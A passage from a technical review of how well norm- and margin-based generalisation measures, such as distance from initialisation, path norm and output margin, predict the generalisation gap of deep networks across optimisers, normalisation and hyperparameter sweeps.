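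But its classes are much closer together in angle. In the limit of many layers, the best solution within a restricted set has rank 2 and spaces the classes evenly around a circle. Ten classes are then 36 degrees apart, compared with about 96 degrees under neural collapse. If we scale both sets of outputs to the same total size, the rank-2 margin is about 12 times smaller. The 20-fold gain in output size outweighs this, so the rank-2 solution has a margin about 1.6 times larger relative to its weights.

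The normalised margin is therefore larger for the rank-2 solution when divided by the size of the weights, but larger for neural collapse when divided by the size of the outputs. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading separation between classes for confidence. They suggest that the low-rank solutions may generalise worse, but did not prove it. Low rank can be an advantage in other problems, such as completing a matrix that has low rank.

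Depth also affects early training. Suppose a singular value of the full product comes from L + 1 equal factors of size a. Near the start, the gradient is about equally strong for all the relevant singular values, so a grows at a rate proportional to a^L. With one weight matrix (L = 1), all the factors grow at the same percentage rate. With two (L = 2), a factor that starts twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so small relative differences widen. In simulations with ten classes, the outputs of deeper models ended with lower rank on average.

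Greater width favours neural collapse. In wide networks with random starting weights, the singular values behave more alike at first, and Garrod and colleagues proved that early training then moves towards collapse. This may explain why neural collapse is common in practice even though depth favours other solutions. These results are for gradient flow in a linear model with free features, so they do not establish how strong either effect is in an ordinary ReLU network.

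## How training settings change the measures when test error stays the same

Training settings influence which solution a network reaches, and so also its norm and margin. To predict the generalisation gap, these measures need to change in step with it. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested whether they do in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They kept the data and architecture fixed, changed one training setting at a time, and looked for measures that changed a lot while test error hardly changed. Most of the norms they tested, including the Frobenius distance, behaved this way. The output margin was much steadier.

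### Learning curves that change shape

Zhang and Louis trained networks on training sets of different sizes and plotted each measure against the number of examples, n. They measured the Frobenius distance as d(W)/√n. For the margin, they took the 10th percentile over the training set and plotted its inverse, so at any given n a lower value means a larger margin. The path norm, which rescaling does not change, was their strongest candidate among the norms.

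| Network and data | Measure | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Frobenius distance | Adam, rate 0.001: long plateau, then a steep fall | Adam, rate 0.01: smooth fall |
| DenseNet-121, Fashion-MNIST | Frobenius distance | Adam, rate 0.01: fall, then rise | SGD, rate 0.01: steady fall |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Inverse margin | Adam, rate 0.001: smooth fall | Adam, rate 0.01: fall, stall, fall |
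| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Inverse margin | Adam, rate 0.01: bump after about 1,000 examples | SGD, rate 0.01: steady fall |
| ResNet-50, Fashion-MNIST | Path norm | Adam, rate 0.01: irregular, near 0.1 | SGD, rate 0.01: steady fall from about 100,000 |

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are image networks with about 50 and 120 layers. SGD here includes momentum. In each row, test error followed a similar course under both settings.

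The ratio d(W)/√n can fall even when the weights move as far or farther, because √n grows 22-fold between 100 and 50,000 examples. Where Adam's curve for DenseNet-121 turns upwards, d(W) must be growing faster than √n.

Training settings change the size of the path norm even more than they change how it varies with training set size. With small training sets, switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate lowered the norm by a factor of about a million. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it again, to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. At this lower rate, the norm fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Zhang and Louis compare this with linear regression, where how a norm grows with training set size depends on which norm training implicitly minimises.

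The learning rate can also reverse the relation between the path norm and the difficulty of the data. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images with a growing share of wrong labels. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. At a rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose as that share grew.

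Another test used MNIST images with scrambled pixels. The training and test images were scrambled in different random orders, so nothing useful remained to learn. The labels formed two classes, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Pixels | Test error | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | normal | 2.2% | 2,980 |
| Adam | normal | 1.6% | 0.17 |
| SGD | scrambled | 46.0% | 117 |
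| Adam | scrambled | 43.7% | 0.08 |

On normal images, the path norms of the networks trained with SGD and Adam differed by a factor of about 17,000, but their test errors differed by only 0.6 percentage points. Scrambling the pixels made the networks almost useless on test images but lowered the path norm with both optimisers. The path norm was a better indicator of generalisation in a fully connected network, where scrambling raised it from 0.08 to 0.12 with SGD and from 0.17 to 5.7 with Adam.

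### Drift after the network fits the data

Zhang and Louis also tracked the measures while training ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST well beyond the point where it classified every training image correctly. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD reached this point after about 27 passes over the data and Adam after about 114.

With SGD, the Frobenius distance and the norm of all the weights then stayed almost constant, and the path norm declined slowly from about 500. With Adam, all three measures kept growing. The path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the run and was still rising after the network had fitted the data. Test error stayed at a similar level throughout. A ranking by d(W) can therefore depend on how long each network trained after its test error had settled.

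Their suggested explanation is that training keeps scaling up the outputs, as it does in linear models, and that Adam does this more strongly than SGD. But their margin curves don't fit this well. If Adam's larger weights had produced proportionally larger outputs, the margin would have grown too. Instead, the inverse margin fell quickly early in training with both optimisers and then stayed near a floor. ResNet-50 has normalisation layers, which allow most of its weights to grow without affecting the outputs, and this probably explains much of the drift.

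To check whether the optimiser causes the measure to drift in a particular network, Zhang and Louis suggest saving the network just after it fits the training data, then continuing training with a different optimiser. If the measure reverses direction while test error stays the same, its movement is weak evidence about generalisation.

### How much a measure varies at equal test error

To compare measures on one scale, Zhang and Louis define the conditional measure spread, or CMS. It considers all pairs of runs whose test errors differ by at most a tolerance δ, and takes the median difference between the logarithms of their measures:

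CMS = median of |log Cᵣ − log Cₛ| over pairs r, s with |test errorᵣ − test errorₛ| ≤ δ,

where Cᵣ is the value of the measure for run r. The logarithm is natural, so e^CMS is the typical ratio between the larger and the smaller value.

Suppose three runs have test errors of 8.0%, 8.6% and 9.5%, and Frobenius distances of 10, 20 and 80. At a tolerance of one percentage point, the first run pairs with the second and the second with the third, but the test errors of the first and third differ by too much. The ratios of the distances in the two pairs are 2 and 4, with logarithms 0.69 and 1.39. The CMS is the median of these logarithms, 1.04, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8.

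Zhang and Louis trained three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the smaller Network-in-Network) on two datasets (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST). For each of the six combinations, they used seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers (Adam and SGD with momentum) and two stopping rules. One rule ended training when the network first classified every training image correctly, and the other when the training loss first fell below 0.01. They ran each of the 28 settings with eight random seeds, for a total of 224 runs per combination. Training error is zero or close to it under both rules, so runs with nearly equal test errors also have nearly equal generalisation gaps.

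The table gives the median CMS over the six combinations, with the corresponding factor at two tolerances.

| Measure | CMS, 1% tolerance | Factor, 1% tolerance | Factor, 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.895 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.945 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
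| Frobenius distance | 1.405 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10³² |

Two networks with almost the same generalisation gap typically differ by a factor of four in Frobenius distance. The factor was between 5.5 and 5.7 for all three architectures on Fashion-MNIST, and at most 3.0 on CIFAR-10.

The product of spectral norms changes by an enormous factor because it multiplies many layers together. If every layer's norm is three times larger in one 50-layer network than in another, the products differ by a factor of 3⁵⁰, or about e⁵⁵. That exponent is close to the CMS of 53.8 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For the much shallower Network-in-Network on the same data, the CMS was 3.6, a factor of 38.

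CMS is a flawed way to compare measures because it depends on the power to which each measure is raised. Squaring the Frobenius distance, as Jiang and colleagues do, changes no ranking, but it doubles the CMS and raises the typical factor from 4 to 17. A large spread shows that a measure's values are hard to compare between networks, but how much this damages a ranking also depends on how much the measure changes when the gap changes.

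Part of the spread could simply reflect random seeds. Zhang and Louis therefore also report an excess spread, eCMS. They compute the median log-ratio separately for pairs with different hyperparameters and for pairs that differ only in their seed, then subtract the second number from the first, replacing any negative result with zero. For the Frobenius distance, the eCMS at a 1% tolerance is 1.61. Different hyperparameters thus produce a typical ratio about five times as large as different seeds do. (The eCMS can exceed the CMS because the CMS pools both kinds of pairs, and the pairs that differ only in seed pull its median down.)

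### Why the margin's stability matters

The inverse margin has a CMS of 0.207, so it typically differs by a factor of 1.23 between runs with the same test error. The weak relation between the output margin and the gap therefore needs a different explanation from that of the Frobenius distance. Variation this small could still hide a signal if the margin changed even less between networks with different gaps, in which case the underlying problem would be that the margin carries little information about the gap. Farhang and colleagues report pairs of networks with matching normalised margins but different test accuracies, which supports this view.

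Stopping runs at a fixed training loss keeps their margins in a similar range, which may explain some of the margin's stability. Margins varied more in Barron and colleagues' longer runs. But inverse margins also settled near a floor in the ResNet-50 runs that had no such stopping rule and continued long after fitting Fashion-MNIST.

Dividing a norm by the margin helps little in these networks, unlike in a linear classifier, because the norms vary much more than the margin does and most of that variation remains in the ratio. The path norm typically varies by a factor of 2.9, and dividing it by the margin reduces this only to 2.6. The product of spectral norms still varies by a factor of about 10²⁸ after the division.

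### Networks whose weights have no fixed scale

In a network with normalisation layers, the norm of the weights can change without changing the outputs. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, takes a unit's weighted sums across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the sums for three images are 1, 3 and 5, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the sums to 10, 30 and 50, but the normalised values stay the same.

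No other weights have to shrink to compensate for the larger ones, as they would in an ordinary rescaling. The path norm therefore loses its main advantage, because the larger weights increase the path values and nothing offsets the increase.

A network is scale-invariant if multiplying all its trained weights W by any positive number c leaves its function unchanged, so f(cW) = f(W). *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, 2026) describes large parts of normalised networks as effectively scale-invariant. *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* (Li and Arora, 2019) identifies the exceptions and gives a method for checking an architecture. The method tracks the power k for which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies a layer's output by cᵏ. A linear layer raises k by one, a ReLU leaves it the same, and a plain normalisation layer resets it to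 zero. The output layer comes after the last normalisation, so its weights still set the scale of the outputs. A ResNet also adds each block's output to the signal on its skip connection, so both must have the same k. Li and Arora therefore add a normalisation layer to the skip connection where the resolution changes.

Scale invariance has a direct consequence for the norm during training. Multiplying the weights by c does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along W. Every gradient step is perpendicular to W, and Pythagoras gives

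‖W after the step‖² = ‖W before the step‖² + (length of the step)².

In layers with normalisation, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so without momentum or weight decay the norm can only grow. A weight vector with norm 5 has norm 5.1 after a step of length 1 and 11.2 after 100 such steps, even if the steps' effects on the function largely cancel. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points out that purely random gradients are also perpendicular to the weights on average, so noise can increase the norm even in layers without normalisation.

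Weight decay counteracts this growth, and the norm settles where the two effects balance. Suppose each step has length ηU, where η is the learning rate and U is constant. A step adds η²U² to the squared norm, while weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². These are equal when

‖W‖ = U √(η/(2λ)).

*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) derives the same dependence on √(η/λ). Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 would make the final norm ten times larger, if training lasts long enough to reach the balance. The effect is weaker with plain SGD, because the gradient is inversely proportional to the weight norm. The norm is then proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, and the same increase makes it about 3.2 times larger.

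In an experiment in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank two normalised layers much more than the output layer. The scale of normalised layers has no effect on the network's predictions, yet the network's total norm partly reflects how strongly weight decay acted on them.

The scale of the weights W still affects how a scale-invariant network trains. When W is larger, a step of the same length turns it through a smaller angle, and the gradients are also smaller, so the direction of W changes at an effective rate of η/‖W‖², where η is the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) reviews several studies which conclude that weight decay in these networks controls the effective learning rate through the norm and does not act as a regulariser. A norm may therefore correlate with the generalisation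 gap because both change with the effective learning rate, even though a smaller norm does not make the function simpler.

### The same functions with ever larger weights

Zhang and Louis use scale invariance to build pairs of training runs in which the networks compute the same function at every step while their weights differ by a growing factor. They enlarge the weights and raise the learning rate to compensate. If the weights are c times longer, each step must be c times longer to turn them by the same angle. The gradient is also c times smaller, so the learning rate must be c² times larger.

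The theorem is easiest to derive without momentum. Start with an ordinary run that has a fixed learning rate η₀ and weight decay λ:

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − η₀λ)Wₜ − η₀ g(Wₜ),

where g is the gradient of the loss. Choose a number α slightly below 1 and define enlarged weights Vₜ = α^(−t) Wₜ. The gradient at the original weights is α^(−t) times the gradient at the enlarged ones, g(Wₜ) = α^(−t) g(Vₜ). Multiplying the first equation by α^(−t−1) then gives

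Vₜ₊₁ = ((1 − η₀λ)/α) Vₜ − η₀ α^(−2t−1) g(Vₜ).

This is again gradient descent with weight decay, but the learning rate η₀α^(−2t−1) rises exponentially. The weight decay multiplies the weights by (1 − η₀λ)/α at each step, which shrinks them less than in the original run. Since Vₜ is a positive multiple of Wₜ, the networks in both runs compute the same function at every step.

For a run of 100,000 steps with η₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the effect of α is as follows.

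| α | Shrinkage from weight decay per step | Final weights, relative to the original run | Final learning rate, relative to the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original run) | 0.005% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99998 | 0.003% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.99995 | none | 148 | 22,000 |

The last row is Li and Arora's earlier theorem, in which the rising learning rate replaces weight decay completely. Both theorems also cover momentum. The formulas for α are then more complicated, and Zhang and Louis's version also needs a correction to the weight decay at the first step.

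Li and Arora tested their schedule on a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced weight decay in the first phase of training with a learning rate of 0.1 × 1.481ᵗ, where t counts passes over the data. Eighty passes multiply the learning rate by about 4 × 10¹³. The squared norm of a layer they tracked grew in proportion to the learning rate, which corresponds to a norm about seven million times larger. When they converted a complete standard schedule in this way, training and test accuracy changed over the course of training much as they did under the original schedule.

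Zhang and Louis ran their own experiment on MNIST, using a fully connected network with a normalisation layer after each hidden layer. They froze the output layer, because training it would have broken the scale invariance, and trained the rest using SGD with momentum. As they increased the growth rate of the learning rate, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude, whether or not they divided it by the margin. So did a group of measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds. Test error stayed close to 10%. The results were similar with and without weight decay.

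The runs without weight decay may compute different functions, because Li and Arora's theorem implies that each growth rate of the learning rate corresponds to an ordinary run with a different strength of weight decay. The theorem guarantees identical functions only when the weight decay matches the learning-rate schedule, so the nearly constant test error across these runs is an experimental finding.

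### What this means for distances in ResNets

In ResNets, normalisation lets the Frobenius distance change for reasons unrelated to the function during ordinary training, without anyone rescaling the weights by hand.

Suppose the initial weights of a normalised layer have length 5 and training turns them by 60 degrees. If their final length is also 5, the layer contributes a distance of 5 to d(W). If their final length is 20, the layer contributes about 18, although it computes the same normalised outputs. The extra distance may come from a higher learning rate, weaker weight decay or more training steps. Most weights in a ResNet belong to normalised layers.

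We can remove this ambiguity by scaling each normalised layer back to its initial length before measuring the distance, which gives 5 in both cases. This removes the effect of scale, but the distance still depends on the direction in which the optimiser moved the weights, which can alter the function. Even so, the remaining distance may not predict the generalisation gap.

### Whether a measure should respond to the optimiser

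Zhang and Louis consider the objection that some of this sensitivity is desirable. The optimiser helps determine which function training finds, so a useful measure should respond when the optimiser changes. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that different optimisers lead to qualitatively different solutions, and that researchers could choose an optimiser for the properties they want. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) argues that in financial time series, where the signal is weak, optimisers can select different functions even when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

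Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should detect real changes in the function. They object to measures that change a lot when only the scale of the weights changes, or when a small change in hyperparameters leaves test error and predictions essentially the same. They recommend comparing optimisers at matched points, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, or using the equivalence theorem to change the weights while keeping the function fixed.

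This answers the objection for scale-invariant networks, where the theorem guarantees that the function is the same. It only partly answers it for the CMS results, because CMS matches runs only by test error. Two networks that each mislabel 8% of test images may mislabel different images, and their Frobenius distances could reflect a difference between the functions. However, that difference does not help predict the generalisation gap, which is the same for both networks.

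The CMS results partly support a related objection, that better definitions can make the measures stable. A standard PAC-Bayes measure varied by a typical factor of 1.7 at a 1% tolerance, while a version that takes the size of the weights into account varied by only 1.09. But a measure can easily be stable without having any predictive value, as the number of weights shows. A fourfold spread in Frobenius distance would also matter little if the distance differed a hundredfold between networks with different generalisation gaps, so the importance of the spread depends on which networks someone wants to rank.

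## How well the measures rank trained networks when hyperparameters vary

A measure is useful for choosing among trained networks without test data only if it puts them in roughly the right order. Several groups have tested distance and margin by training networks with many different hyperparameters, ranking them by each measure, and comparing the rankings with the generalisation gaps. In the larger tests, networks that had moved farther from their starting weights tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the linear theory suggests. The output margin ranked the networks only slightly better than guessing would.

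### Counting pairs of networks

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. For every pair of networks, we check whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

If the rankings agree on 60% of the pairs, τ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A random ranking gives a τ near zero.

Suppose we train a shallow and a deep network at three learning rates each and get these invented results.

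| Network | Learning rate | d(W) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.001 | 20 | 22 |
| Shallow | 0.01 | 24 | 20 |
| Shallow | 0.1 | 28 | 18 |
| Deep | 0.001 | 10 | 15 |
| Deep | 0.01 | 12 | 13 |
| Deep | 0.1 | 14 | 11 |

Among the shallow networks, a higher learning rate gives a larger distance and a smaller gap. Distance and gap therefore rank all three pairs in opposite orders, so τ = −1, and the same is true of the deep networks. But every shallow network has both a larger distance and a larger gap than every deep one, so the two rankings agree on the nine pairs that mix depths. For all six networks together, τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Pooling hides the perfect negative correlation within each depth because depth affects both the distance and the gap.

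Jiang and colleagues therefore use a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. For each hyperparameter, they group the networks that share all their other settings, compute τ within each group and average over the groups. Ψ is the average of these results over all the hyperparameters. In the invented example, the measure scores −1 for learning rate and +1 for depth, a conflict that can't be seen in the pooled τ, and Ψ is zero.

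Changing one setting at a time guards against confounding, in which a third factor makes two quantities vary together. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that detects a network's depth perfectly but orders networks of equal depth at random. In their experiments, such a measure would have a τ of 0.362 over all pairs but a Ψ of only 0.11, because it works for only one of the seven hyperparameters, depth. Ψ does not remove confounding completely. Even when only the learning rate varies, it can change the measure and the gap independently. Such a coincidence is less likely for all seven hyperparameters, but Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards identifying causes.

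### A test on ResNet18

Li and colleagues tested d(W) and γ in their simplest form. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), three batch sizes (256, 512 and 1,024) and three strengths of weight decay (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷). For each of the 27 combinations, they trained networks from three random seeds for 200 passes over the data and averaged the results. The final generalisation gaps averaged about 32 percentage points.

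Distance and margin both had a low correlation with the generalisation gap. The paper's text gives no coefficients for these correlations, but it reports a correlation of 0.98 over the same range of settings for region count, a measure based only on predicted labels. The gaps were therefore predictable, so random variation between runs cannot explain why distance and margin failed to predict them.

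Li and colleagues used 27 settings, but the weight decay was so weak that they in effect mostly compared nine combinations of learning rate and batch size in one architecture. At the highest learning rate and smallest batch size, even the strongest weight decay pulls the weights towards zero by only about 2% over a run of about 39,000 steps with plain SGD, or 18% with the usual amount of momentum. The pull is weaker in every other setting.

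Training for a fixed number of passes also lets the final training loss differ between networks. In the simple model of output growth described earlier, a learning rate 100 times larger adds about 4.6 to the margin without changing any predictions. Larger learning rates tended to give smaller generalisation gaps in these experiments, so this effect should have made the margin look like a better predictor than it is, and it cannot explain the low correlation.

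A low correlation over a whole pool can hide strong relationships with opposite signs, as in the invented example. We need separate results for each hyperparameter to check for this.

### 2,187 networks trained to the same loss

In a study published in 2019, Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The networks were convolutional, with two, four or eight blocks of three layers each. Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, and they discarded the few networks that never reached it. The rest correctly classified at least 99% of the training images, but their generalisation gaps varied widely.

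Jiang and colleagues trained their networks with batch normalisation. Before computing any measure, they folded it into the neighbouring weights by multiplying each unit's weights by the factor that normalisation would have applied. This removes the arbitrary scale that lets d(W) drift in normalised networks, so the drift is unlikely to explain their results.

The table gives the average τ for each hyperparameter, followed by the two overall scores. If a larger value of a measure meant a larger gap, all the numbers would be positive. The table uses the inverse of the margin, 1/γ, because a larger margin should mean a smaller gap. Here γ is the 10th percentile of the margins. Spectral complexity is Bartlett and colleagues' normaliser divided by the margin, with the reference weights set to zero. The last column ranks the networks by their true gaps plus a random error with a standard deviation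 of two percentage points.

| Setting that varies | d(W) | 1/γ | Spectral complexity | Path norm | True gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | −0.718 | 0.234 | −0.665 | 0.049 | 0.536 |
| Batch size | −0.317 | 0.312 | −0.262 | 0.252 | 0.380 |
| Dropout | −0.833 | −0.593 | −0.762 | 0.270 | 0.657 |
| Weight decay | −0.669 | −0.211 | −0.073 | 0.338 | 0.388 |
| Depth | 0.526 | 0.758 | −0.908 | 0.934 | 0.717 |
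| Width | −0.166 | 0.125 | −0.240 | 0.178 | 0.360 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 | 0.223 | −0.131 | 0.153 | 0.374 |
| Ψ | −0.341 | 0.121 | −0.434 | 0.311 | 0.487 |
| τ over all pairs | −0.263 | 0.124 | −0.537 | 0.373 | 0.714 |

The Frobenius distance correctly orders 37% of all pairs of networks by generalisation gap, and 14% of pairs that differ only in learning rate. The inverse margin orders 56% of all pairs correctly. Spectral complexity orders 23% correctly, so dividing the margin by it made the ranking much worse than using the margin alone.

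The path norm orders 69% of pairs correctly and is the only one of the four measures with a positive score for every hyperparameter. Its dropout score is uncertain, however, because the table lists 0.270 while the paper's appendix lists −0.190, with an overall Ψ of 0.280.

Even the true gap, with a two-point error added, has a Ψ of only 0.487, because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps. A five-point error lowers its Ψ to 0.256, a little below the path norm's. The best measure in the study, with a Ψ of 0.516, was a form of sharpness that depends on how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%.

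Most of the margin's modest score comes from depth. Averaged over the other six hyperparameters, its score is only 0.015. The path norm's score also depends heavily on depth, but it still averages 0.207 over the other six.

### Why the signs change

A score's sign depends on whether changing the hyperparameter moves the measure and the gap in the same direction. In these networks, more dropout, a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay usually reduced the gap but tended to increase the distance from initialisation, so their scores are negative. Greater depth also reduced the gap, but it tended to reduce the distance too, so its score is positive.

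Part of the reason may be that distance reflects how long a network takes to fit the data. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by the number of steps each took to reach a loss of 0.1. The scores are similar to those for distance: −0.861 for dropout, −0.628 for weight decay, −0.255 for the learning rate and +0.440 for depth. Over all pairs, τ is −0.264 for the number of steps and −0.263 for distance. Dropout, for example, makes the data harder to fit, so the weights have more time to move, but it also reduces overfitting. The similarity doesn't prove that training time causes the pattern, and the two sets of scores differ most for the learning rate, which also sets the length of each step.

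Jiang and colleagues also tested whether weight decay could explain the negative correlation between the distance and the gap, since it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values. The correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay. The plain norm of the weights did slightly better than the distance, with a Ψ of 0.052, so subtracting the initial weights made the measure worse, although linear regression suggests that it should help.

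When depth varies, the sign of the score for a measure based on products of norms depends on how the layers' norms are combined. The product of the layers' squared spectral norms scores −0.909, while the geometric mean of the same squared norms, multiplied by the number of layers, scores +0.909. The two measures score exactly the same for every other hyperparameter.

The two versions can disagree because deeper networks have smaller norms in each layer. Suppose one network has seven layers, each with a squared norm of 16, and another has 13 layers, each with a squared norm of 7. The product rises from about 2.7 × 10⁸ to 9.7 × 10¹⁰, but the alternative, which here is the number of layers times the squared norm, falls from 112 to 91. With Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms, switching from the product to the alternative raises Ψ from 0.117 to 0.378, which is higher than the path norm's.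 Trying both versions and reporting only the better one would mislead readers about how well norms predict the gap.

The sign of the margin's correlation with the gap is harder to explain. More dropout usually reduced both the gap and the margin, while greater depth reduced the gap and increased the margin. Jiang and colleagues also decided when to stop training by estimating the loss from 100 random batches, so the networks finished with slightly different training losses. These differences had a Ψ of 0.147, slightly higher than the inverse margin's. Some of the margin's success may therefore come from differences in how far the networks had trained.

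### Average success and worst-case failure

Ψ is an average, so a good score can hide settings in which a measure always fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) criticises Ψ for this reason and argues that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction within the range of settings it should cover.

Dziugaite et al. (2020) trained about 10,000 convolutional networks, with ten random seeds for each of 1,000 settings. The settings combined five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then took pairs of settings that differed in one respect and compared every network from one setting with every network from the other. The sign error is the share of these comparisons in which a measure ranks the two networks' generalisation gaps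 in the wrong order, which equals (1 − τ)/2. A measure's worst-case score is its largest sign error over all the pairs of settings.

If a measure is always right for nine pairs of settings and always wrong for the tenth, its average sign error is 10% but its worst-case error is 100%. All 24 measures in the study had a worst-case error of 100%, including the Frobenius distance, the inverse margin and the path norm.

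This standard is severe because a single pair of settings among thousands can give a measure the worst possible score. Random error in the test results is unlikely to explain such a score, because Dziugaite and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the gaps were too close to distinguish with 10,000 test images. Their cautious rule removes pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points.

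Filtering affected the width comparisons most. Of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width, 328 remained, because widening these networks barely changed the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their comparisons, so their scores for width may largely reflect noise. In Dziugaite and colleagues' data, filtering generally lowered the average sign error but left the worst cases unchanged.

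No measure reliably ranked networks of different depths, and many failed for most pairs of depths. On CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than a coin toss on average when depth varied, although in Jiang and colleagues' experiments the path norm had scored higher for depth than for any other hyperparameter. Norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate varied, but their results can differ widely. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, the product of Frobenius norms scored 0.538 for the learning rate and the Frobenius distance scored −0.718.

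Dziugaite and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of the measures. On SVHN alone, the path norm was fairly reliable for about 90% of the pairs of settings. In a separate test, they predicted the size of the gap with a linear formula, a + b × measure, where b could not be negative. They chose a and b to minimise the largest prediction error over all settings. Many measures did better than predicting the same gap for every setting, and the path norm was among the best. The path norm therefore contains some information that carries over between settings, even though it fails the worst-case ranking test.

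### Other networks and altered test images

The 2020 NeurIPS competition on predicting generalisation asked entrants for measures that worked on several sets of trained networks. Mouton's later tests on these networks, described earlier, show how hard this is, because hidden-layer margins worked well on some sets and poorly on others.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark that changes the test images instead. It covers three kinds of convolutional network, each trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data and tested on ordinary images, corrupted images and sequences of slightly perturbed images. The corrupted and perturbed images are examples of covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the task and the labels stay the same.

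The average Ψ of their ten norm and margin measures was close to zero for every architecture, between −0.055 and 0.070 on ordinary images and between −0.041 and 0.032 on altered ones. This average is a poor guide to any single measure, because positive and negative scores cancel. The table gives Ψ for four individual measures, averaged over the three architectures. For altered images, the gap is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on those images.

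| Measure | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance | −0.130 | 0.001 | −0.056 |
| Inverse margin | 0.051 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.060 | −0.077 | −0.116 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The inverse margin looks much more useful on corrupted images. For Network-in-Network, the architecture closest to Jiang and colleagues' networks, its Ψ rises from 0.094 on ordinary images to 0.436 on corrupted ones.

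Some of this improvement may come from networks that did not fit the training data well. If a network mislabels more than 10% of its training images, its 10th-percentile margin is negative. The inverse is also negative, so the network ranks below every network with a positive margin. Its low training accuracy also tends to make its gap small, which matches the low rank. Nakai and colleagues repeated the test without training accuracy, measuring only how much accuracy fell from ordinary to altered test images. The inverse margin's average Ψ dropped to 0.101 for corrupted images and 0.162 for perturbed ones.

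Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets. They scored each pick from 0, if it had the smallest gap on altered images in its set, to 1, if it had the largest. Choosing at random scored 0.394, and choosing by accuracy on held-out ordinary images scored 0.178. The best score, 0.132, came from multiplying a sharpness measure by the distance from initialisation. Another sharpness measure, which doesn't use the distance, scored 0.144. The difference is well within the uncertainty, so there is no clear sign that the distance helped.

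### How much depends on the networks and the stopping rule

These results raise the concern that researchers can get almost any correlation by choosing which networks to include. Adding a second depth to the invented example changed τ from −1 to 0.2. Ψ is less vulnerable to this, but it gives every hyperparameter equal weight, and researchers still choose which ones to vary. If Jiang and colleagues had kept depth fixed, Ψ for the distance would have been −0.486 instead of −0.341, assuming its other scores stayed the same.

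The stopping rule also affects the rankings. Jiang and colleagues found that if every network trains for the same number of steps, those that learn faster fit the data more closely, and the training loss alone can predict the gap well. To prevent this, they stopped training at a fixed loss. But this also keeps the margins in a similar range, which could make the margin look less useful than it would be in practice.

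We can check both concerns by comparing studies that made different choices. For SVHN, the table uses Jiang and colleagues' median margin with its sign reversed. This ranks the networks in the same order as the inverse of the median margin when all the margins are positive.

| Networks | Stopping rule | τ and Ψ for d(W) | τ and Ψ for 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | fixed loss | −0.263, −0.341 | 0.124, 0.121 |
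| Jiang and colleagues, SVHN | fixed loss | 0.177, −0.220 | 0.383, 0.055 |
| Nakai and colleagues, Network-in-Network | 100 passes | −0.120, −0.172 | 0.079, 0.094 |
| Nakai and colleagues, average of three architectures | 100 passes | −0.339, −0.130 | 0.175, 0.051 |

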